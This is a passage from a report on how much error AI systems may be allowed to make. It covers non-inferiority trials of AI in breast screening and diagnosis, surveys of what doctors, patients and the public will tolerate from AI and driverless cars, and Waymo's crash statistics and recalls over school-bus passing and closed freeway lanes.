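Many trials compare AI with existing care using a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the AI may be and still pass. Researchers set the margin before the trial. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

The largest example in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

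The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the standard group, citing the balance between interval cancers and radiologists' workload. The researchers thus openly accepted a risk of some harm in exchange for saving labour, but they did not publish a calculation to justify 20%.

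Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so AI met the trial's limit. The margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 32. The best estimate is 21 fewer, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes zero difference.

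AI passed partly because its group had a lower rate of interval cancers than the standard group. These cancers are so rare that even 100,000 women had fewer than 200. If the two groups had had the same rate, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 34% above the standard group's rate, and AI would have failed. With this many cancers, AI could pass only if its group had at least about 10% fewer than the standard group.

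In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues also describe an earlier safety limit, which allowed them to stop the trial if screening with AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. After 80,000 women had enrolled, screening with AI had found 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings. This check came years before the interval cancer results and would have caught a large failure early enough to protect later participants.

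A margin that looks strict can still allow a considerable rise in errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's software on British scans, used a 5% margin for sensitivity and specificity. The software's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first human reader. This was well within the margin, but false alarms rose from 4.8% to 5.7% of healthy women, an increase of almost a fifth. The software also found substantially more cancers, so the extra false alarms may be worth accepting.

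Repeated use of non-inferiority margins can also let error rates rise. Suppose a hospital replaces its screening method three times, and each new method causes 20% more interval cancers than the last. Each could be within its margin, yet the final rate of interval cancers would be 73% above the original. Comparing every new method with the original one would prevent this.

### Scans that no doctor reads

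Every scan in MASAI had at least one human reader, but a Spanish trial, AITIC, evaluated a strategy in which AI alone cleared low-risk scans. The non-inferiority trial applied this strategy and standard double reading to the same scans from 31,301 women, according to the abstract on the French site cancer.fr. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy labelled 19,917 scans normal without human review and left the other 11,384 for two radiologists to read with AI support.

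Standard reading found 198 cancers and recalled 4.8% of women for further tests. The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers (about 30) but recalled 14.8% more women (about 220), and it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. Many doctors would accept roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found. But a regulator that required a pass on both measures, as the IDx-DR trial did, would have to reject the strategy or admit that its limit on recalls was too strict.

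No woman in AITIC depended on AI alone, because radiologists also read every scan in the standard way. This is a good design for a first test, but screening results cannot show cancers that both strategies missed, which appear later as interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers want further work on the legal and safety questions of leaving scans unread.

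The MASAI data give an idea of how many cancers would be missed if radiologists left some scans unread. In the safety analysis, 30,464 women had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. Without those readings, the AI group would have had 238 cancers detected instead of 244, still more than the 203 in the standard group. A limit based only on the total number of cancers detected would therefore allow these scans to go unread, but six women with cancer would have received a clear result. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time, since they read about 5,000 of these scans for each cancer found.

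### Whether a human check permits a looser limit

Accepting more false alarms is safer when a person can review each one. In MASAI, the researchers told radiologists to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged this way, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased the AI group's total recalls by about a third.

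Missed cases are harder to check, because a doctor has to look at all the scans the software marks as normal. Human reviewers can also overrule the software when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women, 22 readers settled disagreements. They dismissed false alarms from the software, but also some correct warnings about cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

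Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 doctors at a Korean hospital to diagnose 100 ear images, first alone and then three months later with AI advice. Across 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%.

In 33 of the 46 new errors, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original, correct diagnosis. Yi and colleagues think these doctors judged the image differently the second time, and such variation presumably also produced some of the 384 corrections. Wrong advice from the AI could explain at most 13 of the new errors. But a doctor had been right and the AI wrong in only about 41 to 46 assessments, so doctors gave up a correct answer in around three in ten of those assessments.

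The AI alone was 95% accurate, better than the doctors were with its help. It was wrong on 5 images, which made up 65 of the 1,300 assessments. Based on the published counts, the doctors reached the right answer in 33 to 38 of those 65, or about half. But they gave a wrong answer in about 100 of the 1,235 assessments where the AI was right, or 8%. Following the AI every time would have produced 65 errors instead of the doctors' 129.

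If an AI's error rate is *a*, and doctors catch a share *c* of its errors but spoil a share *d* of its correct answers, the final error rate is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

With doctors who catch half of the errors, as in the ear study, the result depends heavily on *d*:

| AI error rate | Final error rate if doctors spoil 8% of correct answers | Final error rate if they spoil 1% |
|---|---|---|
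| 1% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 16.4% | 10.8% |

A human check justifies a looser limit on the AI only if doctors rarely overrule it when it is right. The rarer the AI's errors, the more easily the check can add more errors than it removes. The check may still be worthwhile if the errors doctors catch are much more dangerous than the ones they add, a difference that a simple count of errors does not show.

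The ear study probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. Yi and colleagues excluded completely normal ears and every image on which two specialists disagreed. The doctors saw still pictures and typically spent three seconds on each, whereas in a clinic they could move the instrument and ask about symptoms. They also all worked without AI first, so experience gained in between may explain some of the improvement. The results are good evidence that human review can introduce errors, but they don't reliably show how many it would introduce in practice.

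### Simulated error limits for nurses

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) calculates how accurate AI would have to be to keep nurses' error rate below a chosen limit. For inexperienced nurses on complex tasks, the AI would need 89% accuracy to keep the error rate below 10%, and 78% to keep it below 20%. Tajima chose these limits and calls the results illustrative, so the figures are not clinical standards.

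The main model multiplies the probability that a nurse follows the AI by the probability that the AI is wrong. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from experiments that recruited online workers, not nurses. The 3,502 participants used software to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. He based his assumptions about the effects of experience and task difficulty on theory and earlier research.

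The 89% figure mostly follows from the 10% limit. In the model, inexperienced nurses follow the AI about 94% of the time on complex tasks. If they always followed it, they would make exactly the AI's errors, and the required accuracy would be 90%. Varying the assumptions therefore hardly changes the figure, but this stability isn't evidence that a 10% error rate is acceptable.

The main model also assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the AI, but Tajima's second version does not. In that version, experienced nurses on simple tasks follow even a perfect AI only 57% of the time. If they are right in 70% of the decisions they make alone, the overall error rate cannot fall below about 13%, however good the AI becomes. The percentages are assumptions, but the ear study found the same kind of effect in real doctors, who made more errors than the AI that advised them.

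### What a trial leaves open

A trial gives little evidence about conditions that few of its participants have. IDx-DR found all 16 cases of the most advanced retinopathy, but by the calculation in the section on testing, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as about 17%. In MASAI, a type of tumour that affects one woman in 50,000 would have appeared about once in the AI group. Larger trials help with moderately rare conditions, but hospitals have to collect cases of the rarest ones after approval.

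New hospitals and equipment can change the error rate. When researchers ran Google's breast screening software at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust its alarm threshold. MASAI took place at one reading centre with one make of scanner. In AITIC, according to AuntMinnie, detections and recalls rose for ordinary mammograms but stayed stable for three-dimensional scans. The FDA addressed this problem for IDx-DR by authorising it with only one model of camera, which limits its use to equipment the trial covered.

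Software also changes faster than trials finish. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, for version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%), which MASAI used as its main outcome.

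Developers can test a new version of their software on stored images from an old trial. The FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) describes such a test of a later version, which had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as before. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI scans for the same purpose. This is a cheap way to detect a version that has become worse, but it does not show how doctors would respond to different advice. If developers repeatedly adjust their software to the same stored images, good results on those images become weaker evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

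An AI system can reach the pass mark and still make errors that no doctor would make. Researchers can partly check for this by grading the missed cases by severity. In MASAI, the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive tumours (75, against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38, against 48), so AI did not appear to be replacing mild misses with serious ones. IDx-DR's designers tried to reduce strange errors by training separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages. They argue that this makes the software less sensitive to slight changes in an image, but 819 ordinary patients are too few to show how it behaves on very unusual images.

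Some errors do not count toward a trial's pass mark. In the IDx-DR trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only 5 of them. Another 26 had signs that can indicate macular degeneration, and it referred 13. The missed cases did not lower its sensitivity score because the trial measured only retinopathy. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the other diseases. The FDA required a warning that patients should not rely on IDx-DR to detect anything other than retinopathy.

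## Surveys of how much error people accept

Researchers and regulators chose the pass marks in the previous section. Other studies have asked people who work with AI systems, or who might be harmed by them, how much error they would accept. Many respondents want AI to make fewer errors than humans, but how many fewer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### A misread knee in Copenhagen

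Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen spent almost a year planning how to use a program that diagnoses osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays. The program then misread its first patient's X-ray, for no obvious reason. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) were surprised by how sceptical this made them, as they describe in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* The program was sorting patients without immediate supervision, although a specialist later read every X-ray. It had been wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test, so it had about a one in eight chance of misreading the first patient's X-ray.

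At a morning meeting in February 2022, the team then asked staff how often they would accept mistakes from radiologists and radiographers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The limit for humans was close to the 10–14% error rate of human readers in a research setting, while the limit for AI was about half the program's measured rate. Applying the 6.8% limit to both would have ruled out the hospital's human readers as well as the program.

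The poll is weak evidence. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their second answer. Secretaries and administrators voted along with radiologists, and the team did not record who gave which answer. The questions did not separate missed disease from false alarms. They also did not define a mistake, although experts often disagree about this diagnosis. Some staff had probably heard about the first patient.

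The result also depends on the team's decision to exclude a 45th respondent, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that answer changes the averages to 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. The difference would then no longer be significant at the usual 5% level, according to a calculation from the published statistics. The answer may have been a joke or a misunderstanding, but a larger poll would have been less sensitive to it.

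Lenskjold and colleagues think a short-staffed hospital might reasonably accept the same error rate from AI as from humans, or even a slightly higher one, so they do not conclude that the limit for AI should always be lower.

### What doctors and patients ask for

German surgeons set their limits by comparison with human specialists. Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, asked them how experienced a specialist the AI would have to match, first for screening and then for treatment decisions such as whether to operate:

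| Performance the AI must reach | Screening | Treatment decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist with under 5 years' experience | 16 surgeons | 10 surgeons |
| 5–10 years | 28 | 13 |
| 10–15 years | 38 | 30 |
| Over 15 years | 37 | 52 |
| Better than a specialist with over 15 years | 29 | 43 |

About 45% of respondents wanted AI used in screening to be at least as good as the most experienced specialists, and 64% wanted this for treatment decisions. The higher standard for treatment makes sense because a later test can often correct a screening error, but nobody can reverse an unnecessary operation. Outside medicine, *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports that people want more accuracy from AI at work than in private life, although it relies on what they said rather than what they did.

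Australian dermatologists also set different limits on error for different tasks. In a 2024 survey (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*), 52% of 122 respondents wanted AI that helps them diagnose to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, while 38% wanted this from AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. Almost no dermatologist could meet that standard, but it makes some sense for a tool that advises experts, who gain less than a nurse does from an adviser of average skill. In an earlier survey, 63% wanted that standard. The fall may mean that dermatologists have become more tolerant of error, or only that different people replied, since just 16% of those invited took part in the newer survey.

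Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, cared much less about whether a human or a machine read their scans. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 people rank 13 imaginary services. The services differed in their error rate, their speed, who read the scan first and whether anyone checked the result. From the rankings, the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered:

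| Feature | Options | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second check | None, human or AI | 33.6% |
| Time to result | One, two or four days | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human or AI | 10.9% |

These shares depend on the options patients were offered. If the error rates had ranged only from 5% to 6%, patients would probably have given them much less weight. Clinton and colleagues based their range partly on the Copenhagen averages, so the staff poll helped shape the choices patients saw.

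The average scores imply that patients would prefer a service with a 20% error rate and a second check by AI to an unchecked service with a 5% error rate. If the 20% was the error rate before the check, the second AI would have to catch three-quarters of the errors just to make the two services equally accurate. It might well catch fewer, since AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Patients may instead have understood the 20% as the final error rate and wanted the check for reassurance. Which they meant is unclear from the questionnaire, and a hospital would need to know before using the result to justify a looser limit.

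The participants volunteered through a charity's newsletter, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it. The results therefore show that some patients accept AI readers, but not how common this view is.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable, which means 75–80% fewer deaths. They inferred this ratio by comparing the death rates that equal shares of two groups would accept. One group rated a series of death rates for human-driven cars, from "never accept" to "fully accept", and the other rated the same death rates for driverless cars.

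Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths, against 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4. Their figures also show how far stated limits can be from the risks people live with:

| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half of respondents would accept, from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
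| Half of respondents would accept, from driverless cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate at the time | 85 | 188 |

Human driving was about eight times as deadly in South Korea, and about 90 times as deadly in China, as the level half the respondents said they would accept. People in both countries kept using the roads, so the absolute limits predict behaviour poorly. Many people also struggle to judge risks as small as one in 10 million. The ratio is more informative because both groups rated the same list of risks.

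In a follow-up, 120 young South Koreans judged the risk of a driverless taxi that was five times as safe as an average human driver to be about as acceptable as another group judged the risk of an ordinary taxi. This fits the ratio, but the researchers tested only driverless taxis that were equally safe or five times as safe, so a taxi two or three times as safe might also have been enough.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that only 11% of Americans surveyed said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which the RAND researchers would have put such cars on sale. If 11% of American driving moved to those cars, they would save about 400 of the roughly 37,000 lives lost on the country's roads each year. The survey suggests that people could be slow to adopt cars that are only slightly safer than the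 average driver.

Shariff and colleagues proposed that people want very safe cars partly because they overrate their own driving. The typical respondent claimed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. In a second survey, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. To someone who believes this, a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. Respondents who rated themselves higher did demand safer cars, but people who favour the upper end of a scale may have given high answers to both questions.

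A third study tested whether overconfidence explains the stricter demands on machines, using 1,925 online workers. The researchers told half of them that most people wrongly think they are better than average. The warned group rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% in the unwarned group, and demanded less safety from human taxi drivers. Their demands on driverless cars did not measurably change. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason people demand more of machines, although the test was incomplete because the warned group still rated themselves above average.

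Respondents were strict about human taxi drivers too. On average, they wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a driverless car to be safer than 79%.

### Riding in a car and allowing it on the road

British surveys found much more support for small improvements when the question was about public policy. According to Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases*, support for widespread adoption of driverless cars rose from under half to nearly three-quarters if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 5%. The American and British surveys are not directly comparable, and their questions concern different decisions. A careful driver who would gain nothing from riding in a driverless car could still want reckless drivers to use one.

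When the same British research group asked about personal use, safety mattered more. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the answers of a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024:

| Safety compared with a careful and competent human driver | Would use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
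| Much safer | About 75% |

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the standard in British law, and people disagree about what it means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the term should describe only the top 5%. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard for driverless cars.

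The share of participants who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable standard rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, after the organisers explained, with a graph, that the term meant much better than average. This is good evidence that people will accept a demanding standard when someone explains it, but weaker evidence that they would accept whatever a regulator later decides the term means.

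Participants judged driving mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, and seldom mentioned casualty rates. When the organisers described a road accident, participants rarely excused it. They said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed, arguing that people get some leniency after an accident and automated cars should too.

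Drivers and non-drivers also viewed human driving differently. Most drivers thought other drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers thought most drivers were. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Surveys that ask only whether people would ride in driverless cars give little weight to those who would share the road with them.

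### Why people demand more of machines

A visible error can reduce trust in a machine even when its overall record is good. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They also report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. News coverage may explain part of that rise, but there was no comparison group that had not been exposed to it.

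Acceptance also depends on the kind of error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate software that detects people near railway tracks. Perfect detection scored about 95 points out of 100, but the rating fell to around 70 when the software missed people who were barely visible. Participants were more forgiving of very brief misses. The results suggest that people rate software lower even for excusable errors, but they don't show whether people would forgive a human train driver for the same errors.

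People may be especially angry when something meant to protect them harms them, a reaction known as betrayal aversion. In one study that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, choosing the first vaccine leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one person harm from the vaccine. A driverless car promoted as a safety improvement could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

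Missing accountability is another possible reason. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 London hospital patients and found that 71% wanted doctors to be responsible for decisions involving AI. Only 29% expected AI to make more errors than doctors, and 36% expected fewer. Answers about responsibility did not group statistically with answers about safety and errors, which suggests that many patients want a doctor to be responsible even if they expect the AI to be accurate.

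About 85% of the German surgeons would consider letting AI analyse images if an experienced specialist reviewed both the images and the AI's result, but only 70% would consider having a specialist make a treatment decision from an AI analysis. Many of the surgeons worried about legal liability, but accountability alone does not explain this difference, because a specialist was responsible in both cases. The surgeons may also have cared about the higher stakes of a treatment decision or the chance to check the original evidence.

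Fear of unknown errors is the concern most relevant to this report. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried that AI would be wrong while appearing confident. A surgeon explained that a junior doctor's mistake usually comes with warning signs, such as a missed examination or an uncertain voice. If so, an AI error can be worse than a human error because colleagues are less likely to catch it. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that unpredictable errors may also explain why staff in Copenhagen accepted less error from AI than from humans, but their poll did not ask staff for their reasons.

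The South Korean and Chinese research goes furthest in separating the possible explanations for why people set a stricter limit on a driverless car's risk. Liu and colleagues told students that a driverless car was exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students still trusted it less than a human taxi driver, feared it more and found its risk less acceptable. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptable risk, while fear did not. Fear mattered more when the South Korean students said whether they would ride in the car, so people may refuse to ride in a car whose risk they consider acceptable. The researchers did not change trust experimentally, so they could not show that lower trust caused the stricter limit.

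Lower trust could also mean that the students did not believe the safety figure. Someone who thinks a company's stated death rate might be five times too low has good reason to ask for a stated rate five times lower. If this explains the students' answers, the demand for extra safety should shrink as independent evidence accumulates, whereas betrayal aversion would remain even if everyone knew the true rate. In the British workshops, 35 of 84 people said they would trust independent certification or audits most, far more than chose any other kind of evidence, which is consistent with doubt about companies' claims.

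None of these studies isolates the fear of unknown errors. An experiment could do so by describing two systems with the same error rate and the same responsible doctor, but telling participants that researchers had identified every type of failure in only one of them. If participants demanded a lower error rate from the other system, the difference would measure how much they care about not knowing all the ways a system can fail.

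### What surveys can settle

Liu and colleagues call the level of acceptable risk a political matter. A government that allows driverless cars on the road exposes pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to take, and a survey is one way to find out what they think. If most people reject a limit even after learning what it means, officials have reason to reconsider it or explain it better. Workshops are better than quick polls for this purpose because participants can ask questions and change their minds, although the organisers' choice of facts can steer them.

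A limit can have broad support and still be wrong, because the people surveyed may misjudge current risks or overlook the effects of delay. In Suraci's survey, 92% of people underestimated the number of deaths and serious injuries on British roads. The average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711. Someone who makes that mistake will think human drivers are safer than they are and may reject a self-driving car that would save lives. The survey questions about how safe the cars should be also included no downside to waiting for them. A person who asks for 80% fewer deaths might accept a smaller reduction after learning that the safer cars would arrive ten years later.

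People also cannot agree to a risk that nobody has described to them. A hospital employee who accepts a 6.8% error rate for knee X-rays may be imagining that the program sometimes mistakes mild arthritis for moderate. But the same rate could come from a fault that makes the program misread the X-rays of every patient with a certain type of implant, which the employee might find intolerable. Surveys cannot detect such a fault or measure how often it occurs.

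Surveys are more useful for questions about values, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Patients can answer that as well as engineers can if researchers tell them what a false alarm involves and how much an earlier diagnosis would help.

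## The record of driverless cars

The surveys in the previous section asked mostly about hypothetical driverless cars. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs thousands of real ones as taxis in American cities. These cars are the best-documented case of an AI system with a good average record and failures that its developer did not expect. They crash far less often than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both problems continued after Waymo released a fix.

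### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
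| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have been in about 58. A count this small is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be roughly 85% below the human figure.

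The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and a driverless car can often do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

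### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates differ greatly from place to place, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been misleading in both cities.

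Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so the right comparison is the national rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo therefore raises its estimate of the human rate of injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

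The benchmark still does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new one. To address the age of the cars, Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but this cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments.

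Waymo produced this comparison itself, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Outsiders can match the crashes to Waymo's reports to NHTSA, but they have to rely on the company for the number of miles. Waymo may also lack a police report for some serious crashes when it publishes, in which case it lists their severity as unknown.

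These results do not necessarily apply to other companies' driverless cars, which use different software and drive in different places. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. All American operators must report their crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes, hopes other companies will do the same.

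### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national death rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if there had been no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles discussed in the section on testing, and that mileage combines many versions of its software.

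The category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes Waymo has classified were fatal. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and because they recreate human drivers' crashes, they don't cover new kinds that a driverless car might cause.

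### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. Children were getting off on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists only this incident, but the agency judged that there had probably been others, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

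Waymo later explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo, this did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and was waiting for it would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The fault came from combining two functions that each had a sensible purpose, and every car with the new release had it.

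Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. In an email of 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

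Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unusual situations, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, which the board is investigating together with similar ones in Austin. None of these incidents involved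 a crash.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, and notes that the total count of incidents is hidden from the public.

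Without that total, it is hard to tell how much the correction helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and much more time has passed since then. Suppose there were 10 violations in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 36 weeks of school. Two-thirds would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have halved. The later violations may also have other causes. Better software for yielding to buses would not have prevented the January incident, in which a person gave the wrong answer.

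### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and then resumed it. On 18 May seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

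Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. Waymo began restoring freeway service on 25 June. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Another Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic.

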